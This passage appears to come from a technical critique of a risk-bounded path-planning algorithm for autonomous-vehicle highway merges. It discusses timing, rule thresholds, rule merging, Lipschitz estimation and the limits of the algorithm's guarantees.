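The algorithm brought the braking rule within its threshold after 0.66 milliseconds and found the final path within 22 milliseconds. It had a budget of 50 milliseconds, enough to plan 20 times a second. On average it ran for 50.3 milliseconds and made about 370 risk queries. Every run returned the same path.

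These times exclude the queries. A query for any of the top three rules needs the results of all 200 scenarios, so one plan could require up to 74,000 simulated merges. Wongpiromsarn notes that in practice a neural network usually replaces the simulation. The test therefore shows only that the search, not the whole planner, is fast enough for real time.

Meeting a threshold also guarantees less than the rule names suggest. The collision threshold allows an average overlap of 1.5 cm across the worst ten of the 200 scenarios, so a path on which the cars overlap by 15 cm in just one scenario would still pass. The headway threshold allows an average shortfall of two seconds in the worst 10% of scenarios, which leaves an average headway of one second.

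Wongpiromsarn reduced seven rules to four by merging those of equal rank, using the larger of the front and rear scores for collisions and for headway. Taking the maximum is not a valid merger under the 2019 definition, but it did no harm here if the front and rear rules share a threshold, because the final path met the merged thresholds and so also met the separate ones.

The certified gaps are less reliable in the merge than in the benchmark because the simulation has no formula for deriving $L$. Wongpiromsarn instead estimated it from randomly chosen pairs of paths. For each rule, the estimate is the steepest change in the violation score between paired paths in any single scenario, multiplied by a safety factor. The risk cannot change faster than the score does in the scenario where the score changes fastest, but the sampled pairs can miss the steepest change. If the estimate is too low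 even with the safety factor, the algorithm may discard a box that contains the best path.

The boxes are also hard to shrink in eight dimensions. Halving every side of the starting box once produces 256 boxes and takes 255 splits, but 370 queries allow at most 185 splits. Wongpiromsarn reports a final discomfort of 0.40 but no lower bound, so a much more comfortable path might exist.

The guarantee also assumes that each query returns the exact risk, and Wongpiromsarn leaves errors from sampling or a neural network to future work. In the merge, a path's collision risk is the average of only ten simulated outcomes, so another draw of 200 scenarios could give a different value.
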